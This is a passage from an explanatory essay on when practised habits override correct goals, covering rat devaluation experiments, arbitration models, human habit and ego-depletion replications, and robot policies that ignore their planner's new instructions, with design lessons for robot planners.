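The main lesson for machines is that a plan must be strong enough to control behaviour, as well as correct. An overseer who reads a sound plan in an agent's memory can't assume the agent will follow it, just as a doctor couldn't assume that Luria's patient would follow a plan he could state. Engineers could measure a plan's strength by gradually strengthening a competing cue until the behaviour changes. The studies also suggest looking for failures in new tasks with several simultaneous requirements, and in steps that come due later with nothing in the scene to prompt them. Repeating a command at the right moment may help a robot for the same reason that reminders helped Duncan and Baddeley's volunteers.

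The prefrontal cortex is connected in both directions to most of the systems it influences and learns along with them, so the brain does not divide into a planner and a separate policy. In a robot, engineers can separate a planner from a policy, keep a command in memory without it weakening, and let a monitor cut off the policy's output. They can also run the same test thousands of times, changing one component precisely, which no neurologist can do.

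A robot is worse off than the healthy people who neglected the sign in two other respects. Those people could already do what the sign required, but a reminder won't help a policy that never learned to carry out the command. People also kept responding to the sign after they had done so correctly once. A policy whose weights are fixed after training doesn't learn from a success, so the pull towards the plate will be just as strong the next time it encounters the same table.

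## When habits override goals in animals and people

Healthy animals, and perhaps healthy people, can also keep making a learned response after their goal has changed. Researchers can therefore use experiments on habit to study what determines whether planning or a practised response controls behaviour when both are intact.

### Outcome devaluation

A rat that presses a lever for food looks as if it is acting for the sake of the food, but a rat that presses out of habit looks the same. In 1981, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson published a test that separates the two, called outcome devaluation. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

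1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unwanted. They let the rat eat its fill of them, or pair them with a drug that causes nausea.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, and the experimenters count its presses. No pellets arrive during this test.

The rat gets no pellets during the test because, if it did, it could learn from each one that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would fade. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: pressing brings pellets, and pellets are now unpleasant. Pressing also declines because nothing arrives, so the experimenters compare it with pressing for a food that has kept its value.

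After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want, so their pressing is goal-directed. After extensive training, they press about as much for that food as for food they still want, so the pressing has become a habit.

Extensive training does not always make an animal's actions insensitive to the value of the reward. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, point to two exceptions. Rats that can choose between two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to the value of the food however long they train. The last action before the reward, when the rat puts its head into the food tray, also stays sensitive, though the evidence for this is thinner.

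Brain damage can impair one kind of control and spare the other. In a 2003 experiment that Daw and colleagues draw on, researchers damaged the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex in one group of rats, damaged the neighbouring infralimbic area in a second group, and left a third group intact. Each rat earned about 50 rewards of one food by pressing one lever and about 500 of another food by pressing a second lever. Before the test, it ate its fill of one of the foods.

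| Rats | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Press less for unwanted food | Keep pressing |
| Prelimbic damage | Keep pressing | Keep pressing |
| Infralimbic damage | Press less for unwanted food | Press less for unwanted food |

All three groups had learned to press equally well. When the experimenters later offered both foods, all three groups also left most of the one they had just filled up on. The rats that kept pressing were therefore working for a food they did not want to eat, which is roughly comparable to the case of Luria's patient with the unraised hand.

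The rats with infralimbic damage are more informative for designing a planner. Their pressing stayed goal-directed after the same 500 rewards. Damage to such a small area should not have had this effect if the training had erased the intact rats' knowledge of what the lever was for. More probably, the knowledge survives long training but something stops it from guiding the action. The groups were small, at seven to ten rats each, but damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, also keeps well-trained pressing goal-directed.

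### Giving control to the less uncertain system

Daw and colleagues propose a rule for arbitration between a planner and a habit system, which relies on stored values. Each supplies an estimate of the action's value and a variance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate with the smaller variance then determines how likely the animal is to choose the action:

Q(s, a) = Q_plan(s, a) if Var_plan < Var_habit, and Q_habit(s, a) otherwise.

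Early in training, the habit system's estimates are more uncertain than the planner's. The planner learns more from each experience, because one discovery about the lever immediately changes its estimate for every route that includes the lever. The habit system's stored values improve more slowly, because each is corrected using the stored value of the next state. But each step of the planner's search adds some computational error that practice does not remove, while looking up a stored value adds almost none. With enough training, the habit system can therefore become the more certain of the two.

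Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pellet is worth 1 to a rat during training and 0 after the rat has been ill. The planner's variance stays at 0.2, while the habit system's falls from 0.4 to 0.05.

| Training | Planner's value (variance) | Stored value (variance) | In control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 (0.2) | 1 (0.4) | Planner | The rat stops pressing |
| Long | 0 (0.2) | 1 (0.05) | Habit | The rat keeps pressing |

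The planner's answer is correct in both rows. Once the habit's variance drops below 0.2, the habit takes control and the correct plan no longer affects lever pressing.

The rule fails here because the stored value's variance reflects past experience with the lever. The rat became ill somewhere else, so neither the stored value nor its variance has changed. The habit system's certainty is therefore unchanged, even though the value is now wrong. A rule that compares certainty works well when the world changes slowly and worst just after an abrupt change of goal.

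Daw and colleagues mention a softer rule that weights each estimate by its certainty. With the same numbers, the habit gets a third of the weight after short training and four fifths after long training, so the combined value of pressing rises from 0.33 to 0.8. Control shifts to the habit gradually, but the habit has some influence from the beginning.

Simulations of the model reproduce both exceptions. With two actions to learn, the rat gets less experience of each, which hurts the slower-learning habit system more than the planner. An action next to the reward needs a shorter search, so the planner's error stays small. The model fits the pattern of results well, though Daw and colleagues did not try to match exact response rates. They also concede that there is limited evidence for where in the brain the comparison between the two systems might happen, with the infralimbic area as one candidate.

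Their account also differs from the economists' model of a far-sighted planner and short-sighted doers, because in theirs the habit and planning systems pursue the same reward. When habit controls behavior, that is usually appropriate, because after long practice in a stable setting it takes less computation than planning and is at least as accurate.

Habitual behavior can also become goal-directed again. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry and were tested when they were not. They pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets when not hungry, and so could learn that the pellets were less attractive then. After longer training, this experience made no difference. The researchers attributed this change to the rats having eaten the pellets more often while hungry, not to the extra pressing. In a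 final experiment, eating the pellets more often when not hungry restored the effect even in the well-trained rats. Daw and colleagues would explain this by a drop in the planner's uncertainty. In the example above, the planner's variance would have to fall from 0.2 to below 0.05 for it to regain control.

### Planning only when it is worth the time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, build arbitration around the time that planning takes. In their model, the animal plans only if

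VPI(a) > R̄ · τ.

VPI(a), the value of perfect information, is how much the animal can expect to gain by learning the true value of action a. R̄ is the average reward it has been receiving per second, and τ is the number of seconds planning takes, so the right-hand side is the reward the animal gives up while it plans.

In a simple example, a rat can press a lever or groom itself, and grooming is worth 0.5. Early in training, pressing seems equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, an average of 1, so the rat would press by default. Perfect information would help only if pressing were worth 0, because the rat would then groom instead and gain 0.5. The expected value of the information is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If planning takes two seconds and the rat normally gets 0.05 of reward a second, planning forgoes 0.1, which is less than 0.25, so the rat should plan. After long training, the chance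 that pressing is worth nothing has fallen to 5%. The information is now worth only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, less than the 0.1 forgone, so the rat presses without planning.

Now the experimenters make the food worthless. Planning would gain the rat 0.5, five times the amount needed to justify it. But the model calculates the value of information only from the habit system's estimates, which still give 0.025, so the planner never runs. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, if something such as a spoken instruction affects only the planner, the signal that should trigger the planner does not change. This matters for robots because they normally receive new goals as spoken instructions.

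In Keramati and colleagues' model, the planner loses control without ever producing a plan, so a better world model would not help unless it also made planning faster. Under Daw and colleagues' rule, the planner produces a correct plan that has no effect.

### The dispute over human habits

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue from several fields of research that places, times of day and preceding actions can trigger people's habits directly, without any active goal. Experimenters can create habits in rats through repeated practice, but have found this much harder to do with people in the laboratory.

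In a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, 31 volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer liked it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues then ran five experiments to try to produce habits through extra practice. The last two followed Tricomi's procedure closely, but without the brain scanner.

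| Task | People | Less training | More training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | Experimenters disconnected an electrode |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | Experimenters removed an earpiece |
| Press keys for coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | Some coins now cost points |
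| Press keys for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 day | 3 days | People ate their fill |
| Press keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day | 3 days | People ate their fill |

None of the five experiments showed that more training makes people less sensitive to the loss of value. In the pedal experiments, people cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74% and 79% on average and hardly changed their responses to the other signal. In New York, the three-day group adjusted just as well as the one-day group, even though they had pressed about 8,600 times each on average, compared with 1,900.

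The five failures vary in strength as evidence. In the coin experiment and the New York experiment, the data were about four times more probable if extra training had no such effect than if it had one. The shock experiment only slightly favored no effect, and the noise experiment slightly favored an effect. Even 96 trials is very little practice compared with years of driving on one side of the road.

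Two more teams, led by Pool and Gera, later repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no effect of extra training. But most people in both training groups had not adjusted their pressing at all. The teams suggested that one day of the task is enough to create a habit, so further training adds nothing.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, July 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Someone who feels full may still press because they want the snack for later, or because pressing is better than sitting idle. They are pursuing a goal, but the experimenter mistakes their behavior for a habit because the food never really lost its value.

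They therefore replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that stood for money. After training, they told the students that one of the two would now reduce their pay. Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the other 36 also adjusted to some extent. Fewer students showed habit-like results after three days of training (12 of 52) than after one (24 of 55). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one day had already produced habits at full strength. Perhaps students with more practice were less confused by the new instruction.

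People who still rated the devalued reward highly also adjusted their behaviour less, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same when they reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera. But the correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, and even the strongest accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how people ranked. Weak devaluation therefore probably explains some of the apparent habits, but not all of them. The experiment also changed both the reward and the method of devaluation, and had no comparison group that ate snacks. It gives good reason to doubt this test of habit, but whether people form habits is a separate question. Tests that leave people little time to think provide better evidence on that.

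### What time pressure reveals

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, taught people a particular response to each of four signals. After practice, the researchers swapped the correct responses for two of the signals. Once people had learned the swap, the researchers controlled how much time people had to prepare each response.

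People with enough time answered correctly, whether they had practised for one session or four days. With less time, they often gave the practised response instead, especially after four days of practice. These errors were most common when people answered about 300 to 600 milliseconds after the signal appeared. Evidently the brain prepared the practised response first and then replaced it with the correct one, so people made errors when they had to answer between those two steps.

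This can explain why so many other experiments found no such effect. In the snack tasks, people pressed at their own pace. The coin task did apply time pressure, but it showed each signal for a full second, which is probably long enough for the goal to override the habit. Hardwick and colleagues also required a different response, where most of the other tasks asked people only to hold back, and a wrong response may be harder to replace than to withhold. Their test is not strictly outcome devaluation, because it changed the correct response to a signal rather than the value of a reward. But it shows a practised response overriding an instruction that the person has learned and can follow half a second later.

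Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, explain such results without an arbitrator. In their model, support for each possible response builds until one response reaches a threshold. Habit sets how much support each response starts with, and goals determine how fast that support grows. The model resembles Miller and Cohen's competition between pathways.

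One example is a driver who turns onto the usual road despite knowing it is closed. Suppose, ignoring the model's random variation, that the usual turn starts with 6 points and gains half a point per step, while the detour starts at 0 and gains 1 point per step.

| Threshold | Usual turn gets there after | Detour gets there after | The driver takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8 steps | 10 steps | The closed road |
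| 20 points | 28 steps | 20 steps | The detour |

The driver has the same knowledge and the same goal in both rows. Only the amount of support needed before acting differs, and with any threshold above 12 the driver takes the detour. A hurried driver therefore misses the detour that a cautious driver would correctly take.

Zhang and colleagues object that the arbitration models predict either the same decision time for habits and plans or an abrupt change in decision time when control shifts between them. In their own model, decisions speed up gradually with practice, and its simulations reproduce the classic results on devaluation. Nobody has settled which account is right for the brain, but in all of them a habit can override a correct goal.

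### Whether planning protects against habits

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people who plan more are less prone to habits. Ninety people played an online game in which they chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own box 70% of the time and to the other picture's box 30% of the time, and either box might contain a coin.

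A person's next move after a rare 30% outcome shows how they choose. Suppose picture A unexpectedly leads to the box that picture B usually leads to, and there is a coin inside. A player who repeats whatever paid off will choose A again, but one who uses the structure of the game will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead to that box.

After 200 rounds, the experimenters announced that the container for one colour of coin was full. More coins of that colour were worthless, but every choice still cost one cent. People who had planned more, by using the structure of the game, were better at stopping (coefficient 0.10). The tendency to repeat rewarded choices had practically no relation to stopping (−0.003).

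So failures to stop had more to do with weak planning than with strong habits. De Wit and colleagues similarly suggest that people with compulsive disorders may have trouble with devaluation because their goal-directed control is impaired, not because their habit system is overactive. The word "protects" in the title of Gillan and colleagues' paper goes a little beyond this evidence, because the researchers did not vary how much the players planned. Attentive people, for example, may be better both at working out the game and at noticing that a container is full.

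### Consequences for the design of a planner

The human experiments mildly support LeCun's side. Given a clear instruction and at least a second to act on it, most people drop a response they have practised hundreds or thousands of times. But the rats and the hurried volunteers show that the same kind of control can fail even when the plan is right, so the arbitration rule and the time available to the planner deserve as much attention as the planner itself.

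An engineer who builds an explicit arbiter can avoid the mistake in Daw and colleagues' rule by having the system raise the policy's variance automatically when the user changes the goal. In the pellet example, adding 0.2 would lift the habit's variance from 0.05 to 0.25, above the planner's 0.2, and the planner would take over at once. To get the same result by improving the world model, the engineer would have to cut the planner's variance from 0.2 to below 0.05. The automatic increase works only for changes the system can detect, such as a new command. If the stove breaks and the system doesn't detect it, the arbiter won't raise the variance of the old routine.

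Many robots, including those that run Hi Robot, have no such arbiter. Training determines how strongly they respond to the planner's command and to the familiar scene, and nobody chooses that balance. This may be partly why robots repeat trained tasks when told to do something else.

Delay is the easier problem to fix. If the planner needs two seconds to check a movement and the arm travels at 25 centimetres a second, the bowl moves half a metre closer to the plate before any correction arrives. A good compromise is to make the robot wait for the planner only after a new command or an unexpected change in the scene, when a stored response is least trustworthy, and let it act quickly the rest of the time. Waiting before every movement would make it uselessly slow.

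The experiments also suggest how to test such a system. A robot may follow its planner when it has unlimited time but revert to a strong learned drive under a deadline, so engineers should shorten the deadline step by step and record when the old behaviour returns. They should also confirm that the planner's goal changed before they blame a learned drive. If the planner misread the request and its goal is still "plate", a policy that follows the planner exactly will still send the bowl to the plate, much as a volunteer who still wants the snack will keep pressing the key.

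## Whether self-control runs out: the dispute over ego depletion

A person who has just overridden one impulse may find it harder to override the next. Psychologists call this ego depletion, and since the late 1990s they have argued about whether it happens and why. One explanation is that self-control uses up a limited resource. Another is that further effort comes to seem less worthwhile, even though no resource has run out.

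### The strength model

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term in *Ego depletion* (1998). In their best-known experiment, some people had to eat radishes instead of tempting chocolates. Afterwards they gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who had not had to resist the chocolates. In another experiment, people who had suppressed their emotions did worse at anagrams.

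Refusing chocolate has little in common with working on a puzzle, so the researchers proposed that both draw on the same resource. This idea became the strength model, which likens self-control to a muscle. The model predicts that self-control will stay weak for a while after the first task ends, because a drained resource takes time to refill. *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource* (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016) contrasts this with the difficulty of doing two things at once, since attention recovers fully as soon as a distraction ends.

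For some years, the resource seemed to be glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain. Baumeister and Vohs report that a sugary drink counteracts depletion but an equally tasty, artificially sweetened one does not. But they no longer believe the brain runs out of fuel. The body has plenty of glucose left even after severe exertion, and depleted people can perform well again if they have a good enough reason.

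Baumeister and Vohs now favour a theory that Evans, Boggero and Segerstrom adapted from research on tired muscles. In this theory, a "central governor" in the brain cuts back effort long before fuel runs short. It cannot measure the body's reserves directly and may rely on by-products of burning glucose, such as adenosine. Baumeister and Vohs compare this to counting ashes instead of the remaining wood. The revised theory fits the evidence better but is harder to test, because it is consistent both with tired people doing worse and with them doing well when the task matters enough.

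### From a large effect to almost none

Researchers express the size of the effect as

d = (average score without depletion − average score with depletion) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If undepleted people average 100 points, depleted people average 94 and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.3.

In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average effect size of d = 0.62. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen undepleted person would outscore a randomly chosen depleted one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect.

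The studies in that analysis had all been published, and journals prefer positive results. Suppose depletion has no effect and many teams test it with 40 people in each group. By chance, a few teams will find a d of about 0.45 or more, the minimum for statistical significance in a study of that size. If journals print only those results, the literature will show a solid effect even though there is none.

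*Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes two attempts to correct for this bias. A reanalysis of the 2010 data could not distinguish the effect from zero. A new analysis that added unpublished studies found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardised test. Such corrections depend on assumptions about studies that nobody has seen, and their results do not all agree. *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski, 2019) cites another analysis, limited to tasks that clearly involve self-control, that still found an effect of 0.24 after correction.

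Baumeister and Vohs reply that if the positive results were due to chance, just as many studies should have found that depletion improves performance, and hardly any did. But this argument holds only if researchers would have written up such results and journals would have published them. A better test is a study in which researchers register their plan and analysis in advance and report the results from every laboratory.

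*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), which Hagger led, was the first large study of this kind, with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories. For seven and a half minutes, one group pressed a button whenever a word contained an "e". The other group had to hold back if the "e" was next to a vowel or one letter away from one. Everyone then did a task in which distracting numbers and positions interfered with the right answer. The effect size (d) was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. All but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect, but only three found one distinguishable from zero, and in one of those three the direction was opposite to the one predicted.

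### Whether the tasks depleted anyone

Baumeister and Vohs objected that the 2016 task left out a stage in which people cross out every "e" until it becomes a habit. They argued that without that stage, people had nothing to override. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, answered that people still had to suppress the urge to respond as soon as they saw an "e", and that earlier depletion studies had also skipped the habit stage.

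In a commentary on the replication, Junhua Dang (2016) found that the depleted group reported being hardly more tired than the other group (d = 0.07). In the depleted group, but not the other, people who reported more effort did worse on the second task. This suggests that the first task was too weak to deplete most people. But effort was not randomly assigned, so those who reported more of it may simply have been worse at such tasks in general.

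Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to settle the matter with tasks that experts on depletion had chosen. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people in one of two ways:

- In 20 laboratories, people crossed out every "e" for seven minutes. For the next eight minutes, half of them had to follow complicated new rules about which ones to cross out. Everyone then tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace as instructed, and could give up at any time.
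- In the other 16, people spent five minutes writing about a trip, and half of them had to avoid any word with an "a" or an "n". Everyone then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

The overall d was 0.06, and the data were about four times more probable if depletion had no effect than if it had the effect of roughly 0.3 that the researchers considered plausible. People who had followed the complicated rules gave up on the figures after a little over 16 minutes, 27 seconds earlier than the others. The registered exclusion rules removed 30% of the participants. With everyone included, d rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant.

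Baumeister complains in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that the journal's editor had this more favourable analysis buried in a supplement. But the paper's summary reports it, and the difference between 0.06 and 0.08 matters little in practice.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that the tasks were too easy. People rated writing without "a" and "n" as far more effortful than ordinary writing (by 3.09 standard deviations), but their estimates were no worse afterwards (d = 0.01). The two versions of the letter task differed much less in effort, yet the effect was larger (0.12), though not statistically reliable. A few minutes of very hard mental work therefore do not seem to be enough to cause depletion. The effect was larger in people who felt more fatigued by the first task, which suggests that fatigue matters rather than difficulty, but the researchers had not planned that analysis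 in detail.

Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, found slightly more support for ego depletion using different tasks. The study had 1,775 participants in 12 laboratories. The depleting task was the Stroop task of naming ink colours, and the second was an antisaccade task, in which people must look away from a sudden signal. The effect was small but statistically significant, with d at 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding participants who might have answered at random.

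### What changed when the task became longer

Most depletion experiments use first tasks shorter than ten minutes. Radel and colleagues note that when people do a single task requiring inhibition without a break, their performance rarely declines within the first 40 minutes. They therefore had people do the Stroop task for an hour. In one study of 82 people, those who saw mostly words that conflicted with their ink colour were afterwards slowed more by conflicting signals in another task. Their delay rose from 17 to 25 milliseconds, while the comparison group showed no reliable change. The effect did not appear in a second study, in which 52 people each did both versions of the Stroop task. Samples this small could easily produce mixed results like these.

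Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, tested long tasks on a larger scale, with 2,078 people in 14 samples from around the world. Participants did a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a task that required them to respond to some signals and hold back for others. The effect size was 0.31 to 0.35 and varied between samples by little more than chance would produce.

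| Study | First task | People | d | Undepleted person does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger's replication, 2016 | Letters, 7.5 minutes | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | Letters or writing, 5 to 15 minutes | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | Stroop | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | Antisaccade, 30 to 40 minutes | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59% to 60% |

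The last column gives the chance, calculated from d, that a randomly chosen undepleted person outperforms a depleted one. Task length is the most likely reason for the jump in 2025, but the tasks changed too, and some pairs of tasks may be more sensitive. An experiment cited by Radel and colleagues varied only task length and found depletion only after longer tasks.

Both sides welcomed the 2025 result. Baumeister says that it should settle the case, and that the organisers of the 2016 replication had turned down the procedures he suggested because they wanted something quick that a computer could run. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once studied depletion and became one of its critics, also finds the new result convincing. But he argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that half an hour of hard mental work produces ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied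 for more than a century. He thinks the result does not validate the many earlier studies that used weak, brief tasks, and that each of their claims needs a new test, with about 320 people if it uses Dang's method.

Inzlicht is right about the older studies. Evidence that people control themselves less well after 35 minutes of intense concentration does not support the claim that refusing chocolate for a few minutes has the same effect. But the 2025 result contradicts the idea that people can exert control indefinitely without loss. Inzlicht mentions two observations from outside the laboratory that also fit this result: doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day, and hospital staff clean their hands less towards the end of a 12-hour shift, although other things about the end of a shift could contribute.

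### Running short or changing priorities

In *What is ego depletion?*, Inzlicht and Schmeichel (2012) proposed that fatigue comes from changes in motivation and attention rather than the loss of a resource. They suggested that after a period of effort, people care less about doing what they should and notice more of what they would enjoy. This would explain why a reward can restore performance, which is puzzling if the resource has run out.

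Vohs and colleagues asked people how motivated they had been on the second task. The depleted group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale and the other group 5.14, with no reliable difference between them. This gives supporters of the strength model only weak evidence against Inzlicht, because depletion had almost no effect on performance in that experiment. There was hardly any decline for a loss of motivation to explain.

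In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues suggested that mental effort feels unpleasant because it signals an opportunity cost, the benefit a person gives up by not using the same mental capacity for something else. *When do we experience effort?* quotes their definition of effort as the conscious measurement of the costs of continuing a task. Suppose an hour of checking accounts is worth 5 to someone and an hour of talking to friends is worth 3, so the person keeps checking. Once the most important accounts are done, another hour of checking is worth only 2, and the person wants to stop, despite still having enough energy for either activity.

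In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, the blogger Scott Alexander objects that ten hours of a computer game can feel like no sacrifice, while five seconds of putting away dishes can feel like a great one. If this feeling measures opportunity costs, it does so badly. A defender of the opportunity-cost theory could answer that the brain's estimates are crude and favour immediate rewards, but would then need to explain where those estimates come from.

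Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen also published a theory in 2013, which gives a formula for deciding how much control to exert. If g is the strength of control, its expected value is

EVC(g) = Σ P(outcome | g, situation) × value(outcome) − cost(g),

and the brain chooses the g for which this is highest. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, habits are the default in this theory, and the brain overrides them only to obtain something that they would not. The theory places much of the calculation in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

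In the Stroop example from Miller and Cohen's theory, a goal signal of 0, 2, 4 or 6 gave a 5%, 27%, 73% or 95% chance of naming the colour. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and a signal of strength g deducts g²/4 points. A signal of 4 then yields 7.3 − 4 = 3.3 points on average, more than the other three. The table shows the best signal strength when the deduction or the value of a correct answer changes.

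| Situation | Value of a correct answer | Cost | Best signal | Chance of naming the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 10 | g²/4 | 4 | 73% |
| Tired, so control costs twice as much | 10 | g²/2 | 2 | 27% |
| Rested, but the task matters half as much | 5 | g²/4 | 2 | 27% |
| Tired, but well paid | 30 | g²/2 | 4 | 73% |

A tired person and a person who cares less behave identically here, because the best control signal depends only on the ratio of the reward's value to the effort control takes. Errors on a second task therefore cannot show whether control has become more effortful or its reward less attractive. Paying people more doesn't separate these explanations either, since a large enough payment can make up for the added effort.

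There is good evidence that people weigh control in roughly this way. In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, people performed best when they expected a high reward and believed that getting it depended on their performance. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* cites findings that people answer faster when good performance earns a reward and more cautiously when errors bring a penalty. So incentives can affect how people exert control as well as how much they exert.

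To find out whether self-control itself becomes harder with use, researchers have to measure something other than performance. Antonius Wiehler and colleagues did this in *A Neuro-Metabolic Account of Why Daylong Cognitive Work Alters the Control of Economic Decisions* (2022). Over roughly a working day, one group did hard mental tasks and another did easy ones. By the end, the group doing hard tasks had more glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, and had shifted towards choosing rewards that came soon and took little effort. A build-up of glutamate could make further self-control harder without any fuel running out. But the study shows only that glutamate and choices changed together, and something else might have caused the change in choices.

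*An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* tries to reconcile the theories by treating energy, missed opportunities and limited processing capacity as separate costs. It adds that the parts of the brain that exert control may weaken the longer a person works on a task. In the Stroop example, a person might then choose a signal of 4 but produce only 2.

The evidence best supports a mixed account in which long effort changes something in the body that makes self-control less attractive or less effective, and people then decide how much of it to exert. The original idea that self-control draws on a supply that runs out is the least plausible, and Baumeister himself has given it up.

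### What would tire a planner

If a governor has limited capacity, it needs rest or enough spare capacity to finish the job. If its priorities shift instead, rest may do little, and the job's designer should look at what the governor gains and gives up by intervening. Precommitment helps in both cases because it reduces the need for self-control.

An AI planner has no evident counterpart to glucose or fatigue. Each plan uses electricity, but it does not drain a store that the next plan needs, and no by-product builds up in the network's weights. With the same weights and inputs, the kitchen robot's planner will handle the thousandth request as it handled the first, apart from any randomness that engineers built in. A flat battery stops the planner and the policy together, so it does not leave a learned drive in control. The exception would be a robot in which engineers had built a central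 governor that reduced planning when the battery ran low.

Planners do have limited computing capacity, but the effect resembles distraction more than depletion. If the robot has to follow four moving objects at once, its planner may not search far enough ahead to catch the arm drifting towards the plate. The planner recovers as soon as three of the objects are gone. While all four remain, more computing power would help it but a pause would not. A language-model agent may also lose track of its plan during a long task, but this isn't evidence of fatigue, because the agent's input grows as the task goes on.

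The theories about priorities apply to machines more directly, because engineers often make a planner weigh thinking against time, as animals do in Keramati and colleagues' model. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for putting the bowl in the right place and loses 3 points for the time each check of the arm's path takes. If there is a one-in-five chance that the arm is heading for the plate and a check would save the task, a check gains 2 points on average, less than the 3 it loses, so the planner skips it. It would check if the task earned 20 points, or if faster hardware halved the time. Without such a change, it will skip the check in both the first hour of the day and the last.

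## Whether robot policies obey the planner above them

Even if the kitchen robot's planner has the right goal and sends the right subgoal in time, the arm may still wrongly carry the bowl to the plate. Whether it does depends on how much the policy's movements change when only the command changes. Experimenters can test this more cleanly in robots than in rats or people, because they can change a single phrase of the command and leave every object in place.

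### How a command reaches the arm

In many robots with a language planner, the planner sends the policy short text instructions. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, built such a system for a robot arm that pushes coloured blocks around a table. For example, when the user asks for all the blocks in a vertical line, the planner, a vision-language model, uses the camera image to write an instruction for a smaller step, such as "move the green circle near to the green star". The policy receives that instruction, the image and the position of the arm, and outputs the next eight movements.

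The planner and the policy are trained separately. The policy is trained on sentences that people wrote to describe what the arm was doing, but in use it receives the planner's sentences instead. Wulff and colleagues point out that such systems usually have no mechanism for aligning the planner with the policy, and that success rates don't reveal a mismatch. Their remedy scores how well each sentence fits the movement that follows it, then trains the planner to write sentences that fit better. This can make the robot's description of its own behaviour more accurate, but it doesn't change the policy.

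### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF to test whether a policy follows the instructions it receives. Its 50 tasks use familiar table layouts from LIBERO, each with a feasible instruction that was rare or absent for that layout in training. Some tasks name an object that was part of the background in training, some require several steps, and some involve an object that is new to the policy. The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the named object, whether the robot completes the task, and how often it does the old training task instead.

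| Policy | Completes the new task | Completes the old task | Standard tasks, with instruction | Standard tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 97.1% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 94.2% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 96.9% | 51.7% |

π0.5 did best at the new tasks, but it was still more than four times as likely to complete the old one. On the standard tasks, it succeeded about half the time with no instruction at all. π0, an earlier model from the same company, depends much more on the instruction, since its success falls to 18.5% without one. Yet it completed fewer than a tenth of the new tasks. A policy can therefore be sensitive to words without doing what they ask.

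Some of these failures could be due to missing skills, as with Hou and Zhao's 80 failed attempts. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the old target object from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so in many of its failures the policy could make the right movement but moved the arm toward the familiar object instead.

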